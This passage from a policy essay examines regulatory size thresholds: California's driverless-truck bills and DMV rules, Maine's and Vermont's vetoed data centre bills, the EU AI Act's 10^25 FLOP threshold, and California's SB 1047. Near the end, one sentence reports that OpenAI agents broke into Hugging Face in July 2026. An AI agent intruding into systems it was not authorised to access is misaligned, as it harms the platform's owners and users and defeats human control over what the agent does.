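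The count of 35 jurisdictions shows that California was unusual, but not how safe the trucks were in the places that allowed them. The prohibition he complained of also came from his own department's rule, not from either bill.

### The unions' case

Unions cited both safety and jobs. The Teamsters said that small robotaxis had already injured pedestrians and obstructed emergency crews, and that trucks could weigh ten times as much. Weight is a good proxy for the damage a vehicle does in a crash, because its kinetic energy at a given speed is proportional to its weight. It is a much weaker proxy for the likelihood of a crash, which depends on the software and the road.

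Weight is also only a rough proxy for jobs. A 10,001-pound threshold covers long-distance lorries but leaves out many delivery vans, whose drivers could lose their jobs too. But Chris Spear, the president of the American Trucking Associations, told Congress that driverless trucks would not displace drivers.

Aguiar-Curry's third bill, AB 33, replaced the size threshold with a test based on use. It would have required a trained human operator in any driverless vehicle that delivered commercial goods directly to homes or businesses (Teamsters (2025)). The Assembly passed it in May 2025. In September a senator had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, and LegiScan's *CA AB33* lists no later action.

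### The end of the 10,001-pound bar

The DMV took much longer than Newsom's first message implied. It published its draft in August 2024, began the formal rule-making in April 2025 and revised the text twice. On 28 April 2026 it removed the bar and allowed companies to apply for permits to test and operate heavy trucks. The first veto therefore left a rule stricter than AB 316 in force for another 31 months.

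In place of the bar, the department requires evidence at each stage:

1. **Testing with a safety driver.** A company must drive 500,000 miles with a person on board, at least 100,000 of them in California.
2. **Driverless testing.** It must drive another 500,000 miles without one, again with at least 100,000 in California.
3. **Commercial operation.** It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

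Lighter vehicles need only 50,000 test miles at each stage, a tenth of the requirement for heavier ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The weight threshold remains, but it now determines how much testing a company must do. This gives a maker of driverless delivery vans a reason to keep their weight rating at 10,000 pounds or less.

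Completing the required 500,000 miles without a death provides almost no evidence about a fleet's risk of fatal crashes. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have about 0.006 expected deaths over that distance. Twenty trucks that each covered 2,000 miles a week would finish in about three months. The miles can reveal common faults, but judging rare and serious ones depends on the safety case and on how well officials examine it.

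Heavy driverless vehicles still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, or be used for household removals. In his 2024 message, Newsom cited a draft limit that would have kept heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The final rules are looser and keep them off local roads with limits of 25 or less, though even there they allow direct routes between freight sites.

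The DMV can now also restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, whereas under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. This makes a weak safety case somewhat less dangerous, because officials can respond to early problems without shutting a company down.

In August 2026 the Teamsters sued to have the new rules repealed. The Teamsters (2026) object to 80,000-pound driverless trucks and say the DMV's process was fundamentally flawed, in part because its economic analysis ignored the hundreds of millions of dollars that trucking companies would invest in the state (Missoula Current). In April the union had said that the legislature should decide on a change this sweeping (Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*). The unions had sought this with both vetoed bills, which would have taken the decision away from the DMV.

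Newsom has accepted other legislation on driverless vehicles. On 30 September 2026 he signed Senate Bill (SB) 1246, which from July 2028 regulates remote drivers, emergency response and reporting. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) notes that amendments seem to have addressed at least some of the industry's concerns.

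### Maine's pause on large data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store and process information, and those that run AI can use as much electricity as a large factory. Maine's bill, LD 307, would have barred state and local authorities from considering or approving any data centre with a load of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, when the ban would have ended automatically. A new council would have studied data centres' effects on electricity bills, the grid and the environment and reported by 1 February 2027, according to the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*.

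A 20-megawatt data centre running at full load all year would use about 175,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 1.5% of Maine's electricity consumption. The threshold began to affect plans before legislators had finished with the bill. LiquidCool Solutions, a technology company, had arranged for a supplier to deliver 24 megawatts to a data centre at the former Loring Air Force Base, on top of the 2 megawatts already available, and its vice chair had talked of reaching 50. Asked about a limit of 20, he said, "We can live with that, I think" (The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*). Staying within the limit would have been a simple case of bunching, although the company might have expanded once the pause ended.

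The developers of a larger project could not have scaled it down below the threshold. They wanted to put a $550 million data centre in a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, using the mill's existing agreement with the power company for 82 megawatts, more than four times the threshold. Legislators proposed an exemption process aimed at the Jay project and another in Sanford, but both chambers rejected it.

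Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026. In her letter, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what massive data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The town had lost hundreds of jobs when the mill closed in 2023. Mills expected the project to bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and substantial tax revenue. She also expected it to avoid the usual harms by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

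The last point exposes a weakness in using megawatts as a proxy. An 82-megawatt data centre at a site with a suitable connection may need no new power lines, while a 20-megawatt one elsewhere could need expensive ones. The developer said the local grid could supply up to 200 megawatts without improvements (Budion, 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*). But the electricity must still be generated. At full load the Jay centre would use roughly 6% of what Maine consumes, and the extra demand could raise prices.

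Supporters of the bill also questioned the facts about the project in Jay. Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, said that some of the project's permits had been issued for an earlier scheme and others had not been issued at all. She had asked for proof that the data centre would use little water and energy but had received none. She also said that town officials had learned of it only after she introduced her bill, whereas Mills wrote that the town had worked on the project for two years. Seth Berry of Our Power, a group that campaigns on electricity, called the concern about Jay "a pretext".

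On 29 April, the House voted 72 to 65 in favour of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the number required (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026). Both chambers must vote to override, so the veto stood. The result was unsurprising, because the bill had originally passed by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, short of two-thirds in each (The Maine Monitor, *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*). Some of the opposition was unrelated to Jay. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, argued in the debate that data centres were vital to the economy and national security.

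Mills created a version of the council by executive order the same day and told the energy department to find ways to protect customers from higher costs. She had also signed a law that excludes data centres from some state tax incentives. The study has therefore gone ahead without the pause that was meant to allow time for it.

### Vermont's conditions for large data centres

Vermont's H.727 would have let companies build large data centres on strict conditions. In *Vermont's Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting*, Sibilia (2026) explains that she sponsored it to have rules in place before anyone proposed a very large project, although the state's high electricity prices made one unlikely.

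The bill applied to data centres that used, or were able to use, 20 megawatts or more. Like the Clean Air Act's "potential to emit", this threshold counted capacity as well as actual use. The final text also treated separate sites as one facility if they ran as a single operation under central management (Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026)). A company could not have avoided the rules by building two linked 15-megawatt centres in different towns. Maine's bill had no such provision.

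A centre above the threshold would have needed a contract of at least ten years with its electricity supplier, approved by the state's utility regulator. The contract would have had to protect other customers from the costs of serving the centre, including new power stations and lines. The owner would also have had to obtain a permit under Act 250, Vermont's land-use law, limit water use and generate as much renewable power on the site as was technically feasible. Every year the owner would have paid a charge on 60% of the centre's electricity use to fund projects that reduce fossil fuel consumption. The owner of a 20-megawatt centre running at full load would have paid the charge on about 105,000 megawatt-hours a year, while the owner of a 19-megawatt centre would have paid nothing.

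The Senate passed the final version by 26 to 3, and the House approved it almost unanimously. Scott vetoed it on 28 May 2026. He gave two main reasons in his letter, printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. He thought that existing law, including Act 250, utility regulation and local zoning, already gave the state enough power to prevent harm. He also feared that the bill would set a precedent that discouraged other industries that need a lot of electricity, such as semiconductor manufacturing. He wrote that if legislators wanted a data centre law, they should start from something closer to the version the House first passed, with substantial further changes.

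The earlier version, which Scott preferred, used the same 20-megawatt threshold but imposed mostly lighter duties. It had no annual charge or duty to maximise renewable power, and it required supply contracts only to "mitigate" the risk of costs falling on other customers. It was stricter on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, because it would have banned companies from adding them to the water they discharged. The final version relied on monitoring and water quality standards instead.

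James, who chairs the House energy committee, replied that the bill regulated "data centers alone". The bill's definition supports her, because it covered only facilities in the official industry category for data processing and hosting. But Scott was worried about how investors would read the law, and a narrow definition does not fully address that. James also argued that existing law had a gap, which the bill would have closed by requiring Act 250 review for every large data centre, wherever it was built. Her argument was stronger here, because Scott relied on Act 250 in his letter without addressing cases in which it might not apply.

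On 29 May the House voted 83 to 52 to override the veto, seven votes short of the two-thirds required. All 52 Republicans present voted no, although their party had supported the bill a few weeks earlier. The absent members could not have changed the result, because 52 is more than a third of the House's 150 seats. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, praised the veto and said the bill would have subjected developers to "endless permitting" and punitive fees.

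The disagreement continued within Scott's administration. In September his natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, testified to Congress in favour of a bill directing states to limit what consumers pay for data centres' water. Robinson (2026) notes in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* that parts of the federal bill resembled H.727 and that Scott still saw no need for new state rules.

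### Sorting the objections

| Bill | Size threshold | Governor's main reasons | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California, 2023) | 10,001 pounds | The DMV already had authority and was preparing rules | To legislating at all |
| AB 2286 (California, 2024) | 10,001 pounds | Draft rules were out, other states allowed tests, amendments were refused | To legislating on these terms |
| LD 307 (Maine, 2026) | 20 megawatts | The Jay project was not exempt | To the missing exception |
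| H.727 (Vermont, 2026) | 20 megawatts | Existing law was enough and the bill would deter other industries | To legislating, and to the strictness of the duties |

None of the governors objected to the number in the bill, and a different number would not have satisfied any of them. Maine's legislators would have had to set the threshold above 82 megawatts to exempt the Jay project, which would also have exempted most of the projects they were worried about. California's DMV under Newsom had already used 10,001 pounds for years. Newsom did criticise the size test when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, two days after vetoing AB 2286.

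Newsom objected to the legislature setting fixed thresholds in statute, where the DMV could not change them. He came closest to objecting to fixed thresholds in general when he wrote in 2023 that the technology was evolving, but the DMV's final rules contain several, including the weight threshold and the mileage requirements.

Redrafting a bill is least likely to overcome an objection to legislating at all. Aguiar-Curry brought back a nearly identical bill in 2024 and dropped the weight test in 2025, but no version of her requirement became law. An objection that a bill lacks an exception is easier to meet, at least in principle. Maine's legislators could have exempted projects that reuse an industrial site and its power connection. That would have covered the project in Jay without naming it, though other projects might also have qualified.

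A revised bill can still come too late. Sachs pointed out that ordinary legislation introduced in Maine in 2027 would not take effect until that November (NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'*), the month LD 307's pause would have ended. The company behind the Jay project plans to open its data centre early in 2028.

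## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and adds duties. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, and by mid-2025 experts, France and Germany were asking the Commission to raise the threshold.

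### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Identifying them requires judgement, with the help of benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act spares officials much of that work by presuming high impact capabilities in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's old telecoms rules used a 25% market share in the same way.

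Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

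These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered model safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

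Erben and colleagues think that a company typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will pass the threshold, because it has to reserve the hardware. But officials can learn little about risk from a notice at that stage, since nobody can test the model yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend three notices: when the company commits the hardware, when training ends and when the model is final.

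A provider can also argue that its model does not belong in the class despite its training compute. The provider has the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its actual or expected capabilities. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore seem to have a better chance than one whose model was trained with 10^26. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains in the class.

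### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can put a smaller model in the same class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output.

The number of business users nearly became a second threshold. In late 2023, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2023) classified models by both training compute and number of business users. Article 51 kept only the compute threshold, and the number of business users became one of the criteria for designation.

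*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model, even though it was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Part of the argument is that a model that can design proteins may be dangerous at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, which is debatable because the Act requires such models to perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

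Training compute is a weaker proxy for the capabilities of specialised models. Erben and colleagues cite evidence that it predicts average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Yet under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

### How to estimate training compute

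Analysts estimate training compute from the hardware or from the size of the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

The size method uses the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

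The 6 is an approximation. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct its errors.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The size method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI reaches the same figure.

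The hardware method is less exact for outsiders because they seldom know what share of peak speed a company achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 10,000 of them ran at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations. But companies achieve only 20% to 60% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so the total could be from 1.7 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25. At those rates, a company could reach the EU threshold in 100 days with roughly 2,000 to 6,000 of these chips.

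*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators mostly have to rely on what companies report. Erben and colleagues propose requiring every provider to report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false statement. They also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and protecting whistleblowers.

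When a company publishes neither its hardware nor its model's size, analysts can only infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one case the error would have changed the legal result, because Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

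Companies also need to know which operations to count. The Act covers computation intended to improve a model before release, and Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributed to the released model's parameters. The hard cases include models trained on text generated by other models, models merged from several others, and updates so large that they arguably create a new model. Any definition also gives developers a reason to choose methods that fall outside it.

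### How many models pass the threshold

In December 2023 only about four models had reached 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2, which was almost exactly at the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI's list had 33 models. Epoch AI also named 22 others that had probably used less compute than the threshold but that it could not rule out.

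Twelve companies made the 33 models, and 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI considered only nine of its estimates precise. The list also includes some models that their developers may never offer in Europe and one that was still in training, so it isn't a count of models with duties under the Act.

The rise occurs because the largest training runs keep growing and more companies can afford runs that were recently at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in its 2025 report that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year. By the drift formula, that makes them ten times larger in about 18 months (ln 10 / ln 4.6 = 1.51 years). An Epoch AI page updated in November 2026 gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 for leading language models, which shortens the period to about 17 months.

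Epoch AI's forecast first projects the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, the price of computing and the length of training. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models and estimates how many will exceed a given threshold, counting models that share one large training run only once.

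In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) separately forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The table shows each source's middle forecast for the cumulative number of models released.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 | 30 |
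| 2027 | 117 | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 | – |
| 2029 | – | More than 200 |

The forecast's 2025 figure for the 10^25 threshold looks about right, since Epoch AI had already found 33 models above it by the middle of that year, or as many as 55 counting doubtful cases. Later figures are harder to check because the public list stops in mid-2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months, which is consistent with the forecast.

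The figures for 10^26 are less certain. For the start of 2027, Epoch AI projects about 10 models if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. Its mid-2025 list had only two models with estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but eight others had no numerical estimate.

There are some signs that growth has slowed. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 4.6-fold increase over the following year would have brought the largest run above 2 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Developers have published fewer details of their training in recent years, so such a run may exist without appearing in public data.

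Developers also now have less reason to put all their extra compute into pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Longer training runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

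The number of models above a fixed threshold would keep rising even with slower growth, since a model that has passed the threshold stays above it. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, the number above 10^25 FLOP rises by 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run and estimated that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

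### Why the right number moves in both directions

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Over the three years since lawmakers chose 10^25, that compounds to a factor of between 6 and 149.

Developers can also move some of the work outside the training run that the law counts. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far fewer training operations of its own. Erben and colleagues propose guidance on how to attribute compute in such cases but expect new methods to keep making the boundaries less clear.

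After pre-training, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its answers, to greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this stage, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. The Act counts this compute, but two models with the same total can now differ a good deal in ability, depending on how their developers divided the compute between stages.

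The Act does not count the operations a model performs for its users after release. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match a larger model that answers at once. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation on each answer. If these figures are realistic, the second model would have the same capability at a tenth of the EU threshold.

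Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe three other ways to get a very capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can refine a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge an already trained model. Some of these would not work if cumulative compute were defined broadly. Extra computation when the model is used would get around any threshold based on training.

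The right number therefore depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out models close to the most advanced should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability should fall as methods improve. In December 2023 the threshold was a fifth of the compute used to train the largest known model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP). The table shows the threshold each purpose would require three years later.

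| Purpose | Change since December 2023 | Threshold now |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models with at least a fifth of the compute of the largest known run | 10 times higher | 10^26 |
| Cover models at least as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | 6 to 149 times lower | 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 |

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 59. The second would also be very hard to apply. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and the number has surely grown since. Most would be ordinary products by today's standards.

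The Act's wording supports the first purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues agree that compute thresholds work best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also argue that a fixed ability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for example when people use newer models to defend against misuse of older ones. That argument is more convincing for fraud or hacking, where defenders can use the same tools, than for biological weapons, where a defence may take years to develop.

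### The delegated act that has not arrived

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it decides when that duty applies. Unlike the EU's carbon border levy, the Act has no formula for updating its threshold and no date for reviewing it.

Requests for a change became more frequent as the start of the systemic-risk duties approached. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a quicker delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. It said that 10^25 would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. According to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), the independent experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice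 for these models also called for a higher threshold in July 2025, along with far more staff for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral had two models on Epoch AI's list, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude both. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

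Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 as well. They thought that 10^25 covered too many models, including earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk, and that officials should spend their limited time on the newest. They recommended reviews twice a year, which would consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved and how quickly training was becoming more efficient. Their study appeared in a Commission series but does not represent the Commission's view. (American lawmakers have also used 10^26.)

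They suggested that the Commission could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, half the figure they recommended. Such a formula would depend on companies disclosing their largest runs, and one secret run could leave the threshold too low for years. They mention the growth trend of leading models as a steadier basis.

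The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. In February 2026 the press obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities, which Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that a delegated act on the threshold was "tentatively scheduled for 2026". More detailed criteria for designating models were unlikely that year. By April, Bertuzzi was reporting that the Commission had not committed to an update.

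The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the number either. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not suspend or delay duties for general-purpose models, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the systemic-risk duties kept their original timetable. The Commission's consolidated text marks every amended passage, and Article 51 is unmarked. This fits Bertuzzi's 2025 report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

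No delegated act appears to have followed. In September 2026, Ansari listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force, and there is no sign that it has changed since. If the Commission adopted an act in December 2026, Parliament and the Council would have three months to object and could extend that period by another three. A new threshold would therefore be unlikely to apply before March 2027, more than three years after lawmakers agreed on the old one.

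### The case for leaving the threshold alone

Erben and colleagues accept that 10^25 FLOP "may be reasonable" if the goal is to cover a broader range of models than the most advanced few. Better training methods make that goal easier to defend. Even at the slowest estimated rate of progress, 1.8-fold a year, a developer using today's best methods could get as much from 10^25 FLOP as a developer in 2023 got from 5.8 × 10^25, which is more than Google used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A new model just above the threshold can therefore be at least as capable as any model lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

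Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof from providers to the Commission. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must now notify the Commission and show why the model should be exempt. Under a threshold of 10^26, the provider would not have to notify, and the Commission would have to find the model and justify designating it, using criteria that officials have postponed defining. The Commission can exempt a model that was wrongly included or designate one that was wrongly left out, but correcting either mistake is much easier when the provider, which has the information, must come forward.

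The burden on officials is the best argument for changing the threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, or about two models each if Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 is right. But the Act allows the Commission to evaluate models without requiring it to examine each one. Officials can concentrate on the newest models and still receive incident reports on the rest. The 12 companies on Epoch AI's list averaged almost three models each, and a provider can reuse much of the work it did on safety procedures for one model when it builds the next.

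The burden falls more heavily on small firms. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Epoch AI puts that model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model at the threshold may have cost around $10 million. Epoch AI's estimate of hardware improvements implies that the price of computing has since fallen by roughly a quarter each year. More firms with modest budgets will therefore pass 10^25, and the duties will take a growing share of what they spend. France and Germany had reason to raise this point, although lighter duties below a second, higher threshold could also help small firms.

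A single increase would not last long either. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase would offset about 18 months of growth. Epoch AI's middle forecast puts more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, so the Commission would face the same requests again. Companies would have to plan around a threshold that changed every year or two, often while a model was still in development. Bertuzzi presents this conflict between adapting the law and keeping it predictable as an early test of the Act.

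Raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would probably have left too few models covered. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that figure, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Even if all eight models without estimates had also passed it, the threshold would have covered ten, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues wanted. The middle forecast for the end of 2026 is 30 models above 10^26, which is more than they wanted.

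## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, less than ten months after EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written the bill to stop AI models from causing mass casualties or very costly damage. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

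### What SB 1047 would have covered

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The thresholds were lower for fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an existing model by training it on more data. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

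As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have become the harder one to meet. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price fell by a quarter each year. By 2026 the same run would cost about $56 million, and a developer would need about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The bill also raised its dollar figures each year with California's inflation. The effective threshold would have risen without any official decision, though much more slowly than the largest training runs were growing.

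SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have considered how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and comments from companies, academics and others. If it had missed its first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar figures.

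The bill's duties were much heavier than SB 53's:

- **Before training**, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive parts removed.
- **Before release**, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
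- **Every year**, it had to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2026, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
- **After a safety incident**, it had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill defined these clusters as those that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

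Under SB 1047, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### Newsom's objection to the size test

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to regulating AI models by size at all, though he had not objected to the weight threshold in the two driverless-truck bills he vetoed. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) described the key question as whether to regulate models by their cost and compute or to evaluate their actual risks regardless of both.

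Governor Gavin Newsom feared that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence that people would draw that conclusion, and the same objection could be made to any size threshold. The bill protected employees of covered developers who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, including those too small to be covered, but it did not require anyone to test smaller models.

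Newsom's stronger argument was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The agency could have lowered the compute thresholds in response, but the $100 million cost threshold would have remained. The protein model ESM3, which some want the European Commission to designate, used about 10^24 FLOP. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, that much computing costs about $1 million, so no regulation under SB 1047 could have covered such a model.

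Events since the veto have lent this argument some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26 FLOP, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack in tests than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards make a model easier to misuse, but the resulting harm also depends on the model's capabilities.

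The best-known incidents have involved one of the largest developers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California's Attorney General has sued OpenAI. The company does not publish its training compute, but Carnegie's 2025 article names it among the few thought to have passed 10^26 operations. So far, starting with the largest developers looks reasonable, even though a compute threshold misses some risky models.

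### Where a system is used

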